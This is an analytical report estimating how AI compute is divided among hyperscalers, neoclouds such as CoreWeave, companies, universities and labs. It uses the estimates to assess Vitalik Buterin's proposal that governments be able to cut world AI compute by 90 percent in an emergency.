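# AI compute held by GPU clouds, companies, universities and research laboratories

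## Who the mid-tier holders are, and the proposal to cut compute by 90 percent

AI compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips installed in data centres. The term excludes phones, personal computers and game consoles, although many of them can run small AI models. Five large US technology companies own most of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to Chinese technology companies, a few AI developers and many smaller owners. These smaller owners, the mid-tier holders, are cloud companies that rent out chips, firms that run chips for their own use, universities and government laboratories.

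Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed that the world be able to switch off at least 90 percent of its AI compute in an emergency. Such a cut could be limited to a few very large companies if mid-tier holders own little of the compute, but it would have to include thousands of server rooms if they own a lot.

### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations are most of the work in training an AI model and in running a trained one, which is called inference. The best known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics. Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Huawei makes the Ascend chips that Chinese companies buy. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so owners put several chips in each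 server and connect the servers with a fast network. This forms a cluster, in which hundreds or thousands of chips can work on a single job. Clusters range in size from a rack or two to whole buildings.

Counting chips is a poor way to compare owners, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cover the world's main holders, converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after an Nvidia chip called the H100:

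H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

8-bit numbers are stored in eight binary digits, which is coarse but precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure. The ratio compares specifications, but real output also depends on memory, networking and software. H100e is therefore adequate for estimating shares of the world total, but only a rough guide to what a particular cluster could train.

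Electricity is the other common measure of compute. A chip's power rating, called its thermal design power, is roughly the most it draws for a sustained period. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a data centre draws about twice the sum of its chips' ratings, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. IT power, which lies between the two, is the electricity drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a data centre that draws 50 megawatts in total would hold roughly 35,000 of them. Comparing the chip ratings at one site with the total draw of another would introduce an error of about a factor of two.

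### Owning, operating and using

The holder of a chip owns it. The operator supplies the building, power and network, and can physically turn the chip off. The user runs work on it, often from another continent and under a rental contract. A firm with its own server room fills all three roles, but for the best-known AI models the roles are usually split between two or more organizations.

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning they develop the most capable AI models, but each owns at most a small part of the compute it uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Among the large independent labs, only Elon Musk's xAI owned most of its compute, and SpaceX has since bought xAI. The share that labs own could rise somewhat, as Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs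 in 2026.

The big owners also rent compute. Meta has cloud contracts with Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers, so the chips' owner, the company that bills for them and the user can be three separate firms. A big owner's AI researchers have only part of its compute. Google's chips serve its lab, Google DeepMind, but also outside cloud customers and products such as Search. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

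Ownership can be complicated. A property developer or outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, as with some of xAI's sites, and a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan. Epoch AI informally credits jointly owned chips to the technology company and rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. This method is too loose for accounting but about right for a shutdown, because it identifies the company that can turn the machines off.

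The gap between who holds compute and who uses it may widen. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, interviewed the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028 because they earn more from each chip than other customers and can outbid them. According to 许's Chinese summary of the interview, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, the two labs took about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026, and the founder expects them to take 70 to 80 percent of what the world adds in 2028. Cloud companies and newcomers such as SpaceX build much of this capacity and rent it to the labs. The labs would therefore control that compute through contracts, and other companies could still own most of the chips.

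An order telling frontier labs to switch off the chips they own would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, because they mostly rent their chips. The order would have to go to the cloud companies that supply them, and unless those companies could shut down some customers and keep others running, it would also stop a great deal of ordinary business. Exempting a cloud company would also exempt the work its customers run there. For example, if CoreWeave were exempt because it is smaller than Microsoft, whatever OpenAI runs on CoreWeave's chips would be exempt too.

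### The kinds of holder

| Kind of holder | What it does with its chips | Mid-tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle) | Rents them out, trains its own models, runs its own products; the mix varies | No |
| Frontier lab that owns chips (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | Trains and runs its own models, rents some out | No |
| Large Chinese technology company | Much the same as a hyperscaler | Counted separately |
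| Neocloud (CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale) | Rents them out | Yes |
| Company with an on-premises fleet | Trains or runs models for its own use | Yes |
| National laboratory | Scientific simulation and AI research | Yes |
| University | Research and teaching | Yes |

"Hyperscaler" usually means a company that runs data centres on a vast scale. Lists of hyperscalers always include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Oracle counts as one here because it mostly rents out its AI chips to others, including OpenAI.

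Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI thinks they are probably the most important owners after the hyperscalers, and counts at least dozens beyond the four in the table. "Mid-tier" here means any owner that is neither a hyperscaler nor a frontier lab, regardless of size. CoreWeave, a neocloud, probably owned more compute than xAI, a frontier lab, at the end of 2025.

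An on-premises fleet is a set of AI chips that a company buys and runs itself instead of renting. Companies do this to keep control of their systems or keep data private. National laboratories, such as those of the US government, run large GPU clusters as supercomputers for both AI and traditional work such as physical simulation.

"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's name for compute projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies, rather than governments, appear to own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so counting sovereign projects and neoclouds separately would count some chips twice.

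Chinese technology companies are a separate case, partly because the data doesn't show which of them are mid-tier. Epoch AI puts all official purchases by companies in mainland China into a single category, which it infers largely from the type of chip, such as Huawei's Ascend or the weakened models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls. The category includes both private firms and state bodies, and it does not separate Alibaba from a start-up with one cluster. Epoch estimates smuggled chips separately. A cut would also depend on Beijing's agreement, whatever the size of the owner, because most of the Chinese companies' chips are probably in China.

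Epoch AI subtracts the holdings of every named owner from the estimated world stock and labels the remainder "Other". This category, which includes much of the mid-tier, is what Epoch AI calls a significant minority of the total, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of it.

### Buterin's proposal

Buterin proposed the compute cut in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), published on 5 January 2025. The essay is named after his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Critics in AI safety had told him that this was fine with fifty years to spare, but that human-level AI looked about three years away and superhuman AI another three years after that, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous technologies. The compute cut is one of the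 two parts of his response.

The other half, which he prefers, is legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause. He would go further only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He would then want governments to be able to reduce the world's available compute "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". They would build this capability in advance and might never use it. The trigger would be a warning sign that near-superintelligent AI has begun to do things that risk catastrophe. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a century of complacent work. He offers no calculation for that claim, and the case for the cut relies on it fairly heavily.

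He describes two ways to carry it out. The simpler one draws on existing proposals in which owners register their AI hardware, and inspectors or technical checks verify where it is. Once a government knows who has the chips, it can order the owners to turn them off.

The more elaborate one puts the control into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers fit each new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware with a small trusted chip.
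2. Once a week the trusted chip looks for fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
3. If all three signatures are there, the hardware runs for another week. If any is missing, it stops.

All three bodies must sign, so any one of them can start a pause by not signing. The signatures are also the same for every device, so the bodies could not in practice authorise one owner's machines and keep the rest shut down. Buterin wants this because he expects any safety rule a government writes to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, and he thinks shutdowns that rest on legal orders alone are much more likely to slide into such exemptions. He also objects to plans in which one country races ahead and then dictates limits to the others. He thinks that any limits that are needed should bind everyone equally.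 *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, November 2026) returns to this theme and argues against letting safety-minded AI companies race ahead on the theory that they are the good side, because everyone else can reason in the same way.

Buterin targets hardware because he thinks rules based on training cost become outdated. California's failed bill SB-1047 singled out models by what they cost to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very strong one for about $6 million. He argues that the quality of AI, by contrast, has depended on available compute through several generations of the technology, so cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast-moving contest between a runaway system and the people trying to stop it. He concedes that the effect would not last, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

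The scheme excludes consumer hardware. He does not want kill switches in laptops or harsh measures forced on small countries, and he says that aiming to cut 90 to 99 percent of compute, rather than all of it, makes that restraint possible. The target is a little odd, because a missing signature would stop all the hardware that carries the trusted chip. The remaining 1 to 10 percent would have to be hardware without it: consumer machines, equipment in countries that never joined, and every AI chip sold before the requirement took effect. In the early years, that last group would include nearly all AI chips, so a cut would have to rely on registers, inspections and legal orders, which he trusts less.

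Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the building of large AI data centres. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin replied on X, arguing for a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute, rather than slowing AI down immediately. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium, which Sanders's office calls a "reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In July New York became the first state to stop new construction, with a one-year ban on data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026). Buterin's cut would apply to chips that are already running,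 whereas a moratorium of this kind limits only what companies may build next.

### Where the mid-tier falls

ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) summarises Buterin as supporting, in the same reply, different treatment for "super-large clusters" and consumer-grade AI hardware. Nearly all mid-tier holders fall between those two categories. A university with 500 data-centre GPUs, for example, has neither a super-large cluster nor consumer hardware. Under the signature scheme, whether its GPUs would be shut down would depend on what counted as "industrial-scale" when the chips left the factory. If they were the same model as Microsoft's, they would stop working when Microsoft's did.

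Governments could make a cut by legal order more selective by applying it only to a short list of companies. That would require fewer inspections and court cases, and governments would not need to find every server room in the world. It would also bring back the exemptions that Buterin designed his scheme to prevent, though exempting a laboratory with a few hundred chips is different from exempting an army.

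A short list of holders could deliver the 90 percent cut only if the exempt share, the fraction of world AI compute owned by holders not on the list, is at most 10 percent. At 10 percent, every holder on the list would have to shut down completely. The five hyperscalers own about 71 percent of the total, so shutting down all five would still fall well short, and the list would have to include other holders.

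## How much AI compute lies outside the largest owners

The five hyperscalers owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies and xAI held part of the remaining 29 percent or so, which left the mid-tier with about a fifth of the world total, or roughly 4 million H100e. CoreWeave owned about a fifth of the mid-tier's compute, and most of the rest belonged to owners that Epoch AI does not list individually.

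These are all estimates, because companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy and sellers often publish only their revenue. When Nvidia began shipping its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, it gave neither a shipment count nor an average price (Blackwood, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, 2026). Anyone estimating who owns the chips therefore has to work from financial figures.

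### From revenue to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each major designer has sold, then divides those totals among owners. The data cover 2022 through 2025 and include chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

In the simplest case, the number of chips is revenue divided by average price. AMD disclosed $390 million of sales in China in 2025 for the MI308X, a chip it designed for that market. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $12,000, which gives 32,500 chips. Nvidia's chip numbers are harder to estimate because it sells several types at once, so the model also includes an estimate of the mix. Prices come from the press, analysts and research firms, and some companies and analysts give chip volumes directly.

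Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner. Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainium chips through 2025, because both companies rented them out instead of selling them. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and go to a much wider range of buyers, so most of the work is estimating how many each owner has.

Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3, Amazon at 7.5 and Google's parent company at 5.6. Data centres made up about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and these companies buy few of its other products, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is about 21 percent. The research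 firm Omdia estimated chip purchases instead, and put Microsoft's at 485,000 in 2024, more than twice Meta's.

The analysts' figures mostly describe 2024, and Nvidia sold almost three times as much compute in 2025. Epoch AI updated them by comparing them with the companies' spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11 percent, a smaller fraction of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, even though that spending was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate for Meta to about 13 percent. For 2025, it kept Microsoft at 21 percent and estimated about 9 percent each for Amazon and Google and 7 or 8 percent for Oracle. Oracle's figure is the least certain because few analysts have covered its purchases.

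A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5 to 10 percent compared with what neoclouds pay. If hyperscalers own a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then their share of the chips is larger than their share of revenue by this factor:

factor = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at one half and *d* between 0.05 and 0.10, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, so the discount adds two or three percentage points to the hyperscalers' share.

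Epoch AI also assumes that hyperscalers buy the same mix of Nvidia chips as other customers outside China. Nvidia's November 2026 results, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, give this some support. Nvidia lists the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle as companies already running its newest racks, so neoclouds evidently don't have to wait for hyperscalers to finish upgrading.

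Estimates for other owners rest on different evidence. xAI keeps nearly all its chips at two large sites near Memphis, so Epoch AI uses the capacity of those sites to estimate its total at about 550,000 H100e. CoreWeave, a publicly traded company, publishes enough about its chips and power supply for a separate estimate of about 850,000 H100e. The ownership of AMD's chips is the least certain, because the split between customers depends mainly on one firm's figures for 2024. Estimates of Meta's share of most of AMD's 2025 chips range from 30 to 60 percent, but AMD's part of the world total is small enough that this uncertainty has little effect on it.

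Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is. For Google's TPUs, the central estimate is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Such intervals reflect only the uncertainties that the modellers included. If they misunderstood which companies Nvidia means by "hyperscalers", more repetitions would not reveal the mistake.

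Epoch AI's "Other" category is the least reliable number in the data because it is a residual, so errors in all the other estimates carry over into it. An error of three percentage points is small relative to the hyperscalers' 71 percent share, but it is more than a sixth of the 17 percent residual.

### The world stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's compute at about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total. The world total was therefore about 20 million H100e. Applying the published shares to that total gives the following breakdown, with the residual calculated by subtraction.

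| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.2 | 46% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Residual | 3.4 | 17% |
| **Total** | **20** | **100%** |

CoreWeave and the residual together account for 21 percent of the world stock, or about 4.25 million H100e, but not all of that is mid-tier. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. It assumes that none of these chips came from sales to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they must be in the residual. Subtracting them leaves the mid-tier with between 2.7 and 4 million H100e, or 13 to 20 percent. Even the low end is above the 10 percent that a 90 percent cut could leave running.

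Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The series stops there because the figures for early 2026 were not yet final. China's share, just over 5 percent, has fallen over time.

An Epoch AI newsletter about the same dataset puts the hyperscalers' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The April 2026 announcement that launched the data already gave over 70 percent, and neither post explains the difference. Both of the newsletter's figures are three or four points lower, which looks more like a revision of the whole series than a correction to one quarter, though some of the gap could be rounding. If two-thirds were right, the remainder would be about 4.3 million H100e instead of 3.4 million.

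The world stock figure omits some chips, such as the hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips that Meta has deployed. Including them would raise the hyperscalers' share a little. Coverage is also weaker before 2023, so laboratories and universities with older machines may own slightly more compute than the data show, though old chips add little to totals measured in H100e.

### Nvidia's own division of its customers

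Nearly all the compute in the residual comes from Nvidia chips. In May 2026 Nvidia began reporting its data-centre revenue separately for two groups of customers (Nvidia 2026). "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" (ACIE) covers all other data-centre customers.

Nvidia's ACIE category is fairly close to the mid-tier. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, describes it as covering sovereign projects, regional neoclouds and companies' own data centres (Estrada 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*). But Nvidia's definition names no companies, so it is unclear where xAI or the big Chinese internet companies belong.

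Nvidia also recalculated its earlier results on the new basis. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is nearly the same as calendar 2025.

| Period | Data-centre revenue, $ billion | ACIE, $ billion | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 115.2 | 61.4 | 53% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 193.7 | 88.1 | 45% |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 (to April 2026) | 75.2 | 37.4 | 50% |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 (to July 2026) | 89.0 | 40.3 | 45% |
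| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 (to October 2026) | 107.6 | 47.5 (unconfirmed) | 44% |

The fall from 53 to 45 percent is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the hyperscalers' share grew over the same period. The 50 percent in early 2026 looks like a reversal, but ACIE's share was 45 percent in the quarter Kress reported on in August. She told investors then that ACIE "will represent roughly half" of the data-centre business.

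The reversal may not have happened, because Nvidia seems to have changed the categories after May. Estrada reports that hyperscale revenue in the second quarter was $49 billion, up 13 percent from the quarter before. That implies about $43 billion in the first quarter, but Nvidia reported $37.9 billion in May. If Nvidia later moved the difference of roughly $5 billion from ACIE to Hyperscale, ACIE's first-quarter share would be about 43 percent instead of 50.

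The result is less dramatic for growth over a full year. S&P Global (2026) reports that ACIE revenue in the second quarter was 138 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies $16.9 billion for the earlier quarter. Nvidia's May figure was $17.2 billion, so any change for that quarter was small.

Nvidia's headline results for the third quarter include only the data-centre total of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. An ACIE revenue figure of $47.5 billion is circulating, with a growth rate of 195 percent. If that figure and growth rate are both right, ACIE revenue was $16.1 billion a year earlier, but Nvidia's May series lists $20.9 billion for that quarter. The gap is again nearly $5 billion, in the same direction.

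This pattern could arise if Nvidia had reclassified a customer that buys in large, irregular batches. The gap would be wide in quarters when that customer bought a lot and narrow when it bought little. One or two of the reported growth rates could also be wrong. In either case, the 50 percent figure for early 2026 is weak evidence that the mid-tier is catching up. A steady share of around 45 percent fits the other figures better.

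### Why 45 percent of revenue is 29 percent of compute

ACIE customers accounted for 45 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, but owners other than the hyperscalers held only 29 percent of the world's compute at the end of that year. Most of the gap comes from chips that Nvidia does not make. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own around 60 percent of all Nvidia compute, which leaves about 40 percent for others. The world total also includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, all of which belonged to hyperscalers until the end of 2025. Counting these, along with the much smaller numbers of AMD and Huawei chips, lowers the share held by others from 40 to 29 percent.

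Discounts explain part of the remaining difference between 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue and 40 percent of its compute. The formula above gives the hyperscalers 56 or 57 percent of the chips for 55 percent of the revenue.

Networking may have the opposite effect. It made up about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026. A small cluster needs less networking per chip than a large one, so a small buyer may get more compute per dollar. Epoch AI reasonably leaves this out, on the ground that most other customers' chips probably also go to commercial-scale data centres.

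Nvidia sold almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so recent sales make up most of the stock. This limits the effect of comparing one year's sales with a stock built up over several years. Weighted by the compute sold in each year, ACIE's share of revenue averages about 47 percent over the two years. After the discount, Nvidia's accounts suggest that hyperscalers own about 55 percent of its compute, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 60 percent.

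The remaining five points probably arise because the sources draw the boundary differently. Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, a month before Nvidia published the new split, so it had to rely on Nvidia's earlier remarks to investors. In several of those remarks, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI took that term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and added Meta on top.

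Nvidia's new Hyperscale category is smaller in some quarters than its old figure for large cloud providers, although it should be clearly larger because it ought to include Meta too. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia originally said that large cloud providers made up just under 50 percent of data-centre revenue, but its recalculated series puts Hyperscale at 45 percent. For the following quarter, the old figure was about 50 percent and the new one is 58 percent. Either the new category leaves out some purchases that the old one included, or Nvidia has revised its view of where some of the chips went.

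Nvidia is not always certain where its chips end up. It sells many of them to server makers and distributors, and estimates the final customer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In the year to January 2026, around 20 percent of its revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of their data-centre purchases were for end customers in the US and Europe. Nvidia gives its Hyperscale and ACIE figures to the nearest million dollars, but it uses estimates of this kind to divide sales between the two categories.

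If Nvidia's split is right and covers the same five companies, the hyperscalers' share of world compute would fall from 71 to about 68 percent, and the residual would grow by around 700,000 H100e. This is close to the lower figure in Epoch AI's newsletter, although that may be a coincidence.

Both sources also count chips that have not yet been switched on. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its direct customer, which is often a server maker. The servers may then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI makes no general correction for this delay, so its totals are somewhat higher than the compute in use. Neither source counts Nvidia's own unsold stock, worth about $21 billion at the end of 2025 and $31.6 billion by July 2026, according to the company's second-quarter accounts (Nvidia, 2026). If AI chips were ordered to be shut down, some would therefore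 not yet be installed.

### How large the residual is

Epoch AI says that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners it does not list, but does not say how many chips that is. xAI's 550,000 H100e are around 3 percent of Nvidia's sales since 2022, so total sales would be about 18 million H100e, and the unlisted owners' quarter would be about 4.6 million.

The estimate of 18 million H100e for Nvidia chips is probably too high. Adding almost 4 million H100e of TPUs would bring the total to about 22 million, which is more than the world stock of about 20 million even before counting Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips. The problem is that the estimate relies on xAI's share, a small percentage that has been rounded. If xAI's true share were 4 percent, the Nvidia total would be under 14 million.

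The world stock gives a better estimate of Nvidia's total:

1. The 29 percent of compute outside the hyperscalers is 5.8 million H100e.
2. Chinese companies officially own just over 1 million, of which only about 400,000 is Nvidia compute. The other 600,000 or so comes from Huawei and AMD.
3. That leaves about 5.2 million H100e outside the hyperscalers, nearly all of it from Nvidia.
4. If those 5.2 million are 40 percent of Nvidia's compute, the whole is about 13 million.

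Oracle's purchases provide a check on estimates of Nvidia's total sales. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, or 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips. If so, Nvidia sold between 6 and 7 million H100e in those nine months, and perhaps 9 or 10 million in the full year. Adding about a third of the full-year figure for 2024 and about a million for earlier years gives a total of about 14 million.

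A quarter of 13 or 14 million H100e is between 3.2 and 3.5 million, which agrees with the 3.4 million in the table, partly because all these figures come from the same model. The residual could be 4 to 5 million if the hyperscalers' share is closer to two-thirds.

Very little of this compute has a publicly known owner. CoreWeave has cited a third party's estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. CoreWeave benefits from this claim, and Epoch AI repeats it without saying whether "larger" refers to chips, power or revenue. But Epoch AI also looked briefly at the better-known competitors and found none close to CoreWeave's size.

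If the comparison holds for compute, those 15 companies together own less than 850,000 H100e, and others must own at least 2.5 million H100e of the residual. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e of training capacity, which is only a small part of that 2.5 million.

Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own a majority of Nvidia's unlisted compute, which would be at least 1.7 million H100e. The 15 companies could hold at most half of that amount, so neoclouds that are smaller or based outside the US and Europe would have to own the rest. Together, these dozens of firms would own at least as much compute as CoreWeave. The remaining unlisted compute would be diverted chips, companies' own fleets, and the machines of laboratories and universities, in proportions that cannot be determined from the sales data.

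### Growth since the end of 2025

The figure of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 is already well out of date. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $272 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, compared with $194 billion in all of fiscal 2026. If a dollar bought as much compute as it had the year before, Nvidia sold around 13 million H100e in those nine months, about as much as the total stock of Nvidia compute at the end of 2025. The true figure could be higher, because newer chips tend to provide more compute per dollar, or lower, because a growing part of the revenue comes from networking.

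The shares have probably changed less than the totals. ACIE's share of Nvidia's revenue seems to have stayed at around 45 percent, so the mid-tier should own about the same fraction of Nvidia's compute as before, but about twice as many H100e. The mid-tier's share of all AI compute also depends on how many chips Google and Amazon have made for themselves.

Google is no longer the only owner of its TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them in late 2025 and early 2026 through the chip company Broadcom, which spoke of delivering 1 gigawatt's worth in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs that analysts expected for the year. At 2.3 H100e each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. These chips would lower the hyperscalers' share but not raise the mid-tier's, because Anthropic is a frontier lab.

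## CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the largest and best-documented mid-tier holder. It owned about 4 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The company was founded in 2017 and has had to publish regular accounts since it listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025. Those accounts almost entirely describe its AI fleet, because nearly all of its business is renting out AI compute, mostly Nvidia's.

Much of this capacity serves Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not obvious that a cut should treat CoreWeave separately from them.

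### Converting power into chips

CoreWeave disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity in megawatts (MW) for the end of each year from 2022 to 2024, but only its power capacity for 2025. Epoch AI uses the earlier years to work out how much power each GPU needs, then converts the later power figures into numbers of GPUs.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity | Average watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
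| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 |

CoreWeave's 2022 fleet was a mix of older chips that used less power. Epoch AI leaves them out of its total because CoreWeave has probably retired many of them and the rest would hardly affect the result. Average power per chip more than doubled in 2023, which suggests a large delivery of H100s. CoreWeave had ordered $100 million worth of H100s in the summer of 2022.

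The additions during 2024 give the cleanest ratio, because they consisted almost entirely of one kind of chip. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW that year:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all the new GPUs must have been H100s or H200s. Both belong to the Hopper generation, which made up 95 percent of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024, and CoreWeave did not deploy the next generation, Blackwell, until early 2025. The H200 is a later version of the H100, and both are rated at 700 watts. That is about 48 percent of the 1,472 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment use the remainder.

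Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports its megawatts as IT power, as companies of this kind usually do. A separate calculation supports this. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives 1,454 watts. CoreWeave's watts per GPU are not clearly higher than that, as they should be if its figures included cooling.

No such ratio exists for Blackwell chips, because CoreWeave has not published a GPU count since it began installing them. Epoch AI instead takes the power rating of the most common server for each chip and adds the same 14 percent.

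| Chip | Power rating | IT power per GPU | Chip's part of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W | 48% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 1,200 W | 2,080 W | 58% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 1,400 W | 2,258 W | 62% |

These figures exclude cooling, so the rule of thumb that a whole data centre draws twice its chips' rated power is a little too low for H100s, though it works better for Blackwell.

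### The fleet at the end of 2025

CoreWeave's capacity grew from 360 MW to 850 MW during 2025, and more than half of the increase came in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI estimates how each quarter's new megawatts were divided among chip types by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix Nvidia was selling to customers outside China.

The estimate also allows for the time between buying a chip and switching it on: three months for the first half of the year, in line with what CoreWeave told investors, and about five weeks for the last quarter. A GPU costs at least $30,000 to $40,000, so storing three months' supply would by then have tied up billions of dollars. CoreWeave also reported that it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the buildings.

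On these assumptions, the 490 MW added in 2025 powered about 247,000 GPUs, which brought the working fleet to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. The number of GPUs doubled in a year, but compute tripled because a Blackwell GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100e.

Epoch AI then adds chips that CoreWeave had probably bought for early 2026 but not yet installed, which brings its final estimate to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes the uninstalled stock as 79,000 GPUs, but that would bring the total to 576,000. The 79,000 is probably a number of H100e, because the stock was meant to fill between 58 and 80 MW, enough for about 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwell GPUs.

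Epoch AI checks the estimate of CoreWeave's working fleet in two ways, starting with revenue. If Hopper GPUs rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell GPUs for $3, and customers pay for 80 percent of the available hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The result depends directly on the assumed rents, so this check could expose an estimate that was off by half, but not one off by a tenth.

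The other check compares CoreWeave with OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 MW would power 734,000 H100e, 6 percent less than the main estimate.

Some of this agreement may be luck. Abilene uses Blackwell chips, which at 2,080 watts each should provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. CoreWeave's fleet was half Hopper, which provides only about 680, so it should have had much less compute per megawatt than Abilene, but Epoch AI's estimates give it slightly more. Abilene may have had power capacity with no chips installed yet, or Blackwell clusters may need more power than their server ratings suggest. If they do, and the 490 MW that CoreWeave added in 2025 held only 864 H100e per megawatt, its working fleet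 was about 670,000 H100e. Epoch AI's published range of 758,000 to 805,000 is too narrow to include this possibility.

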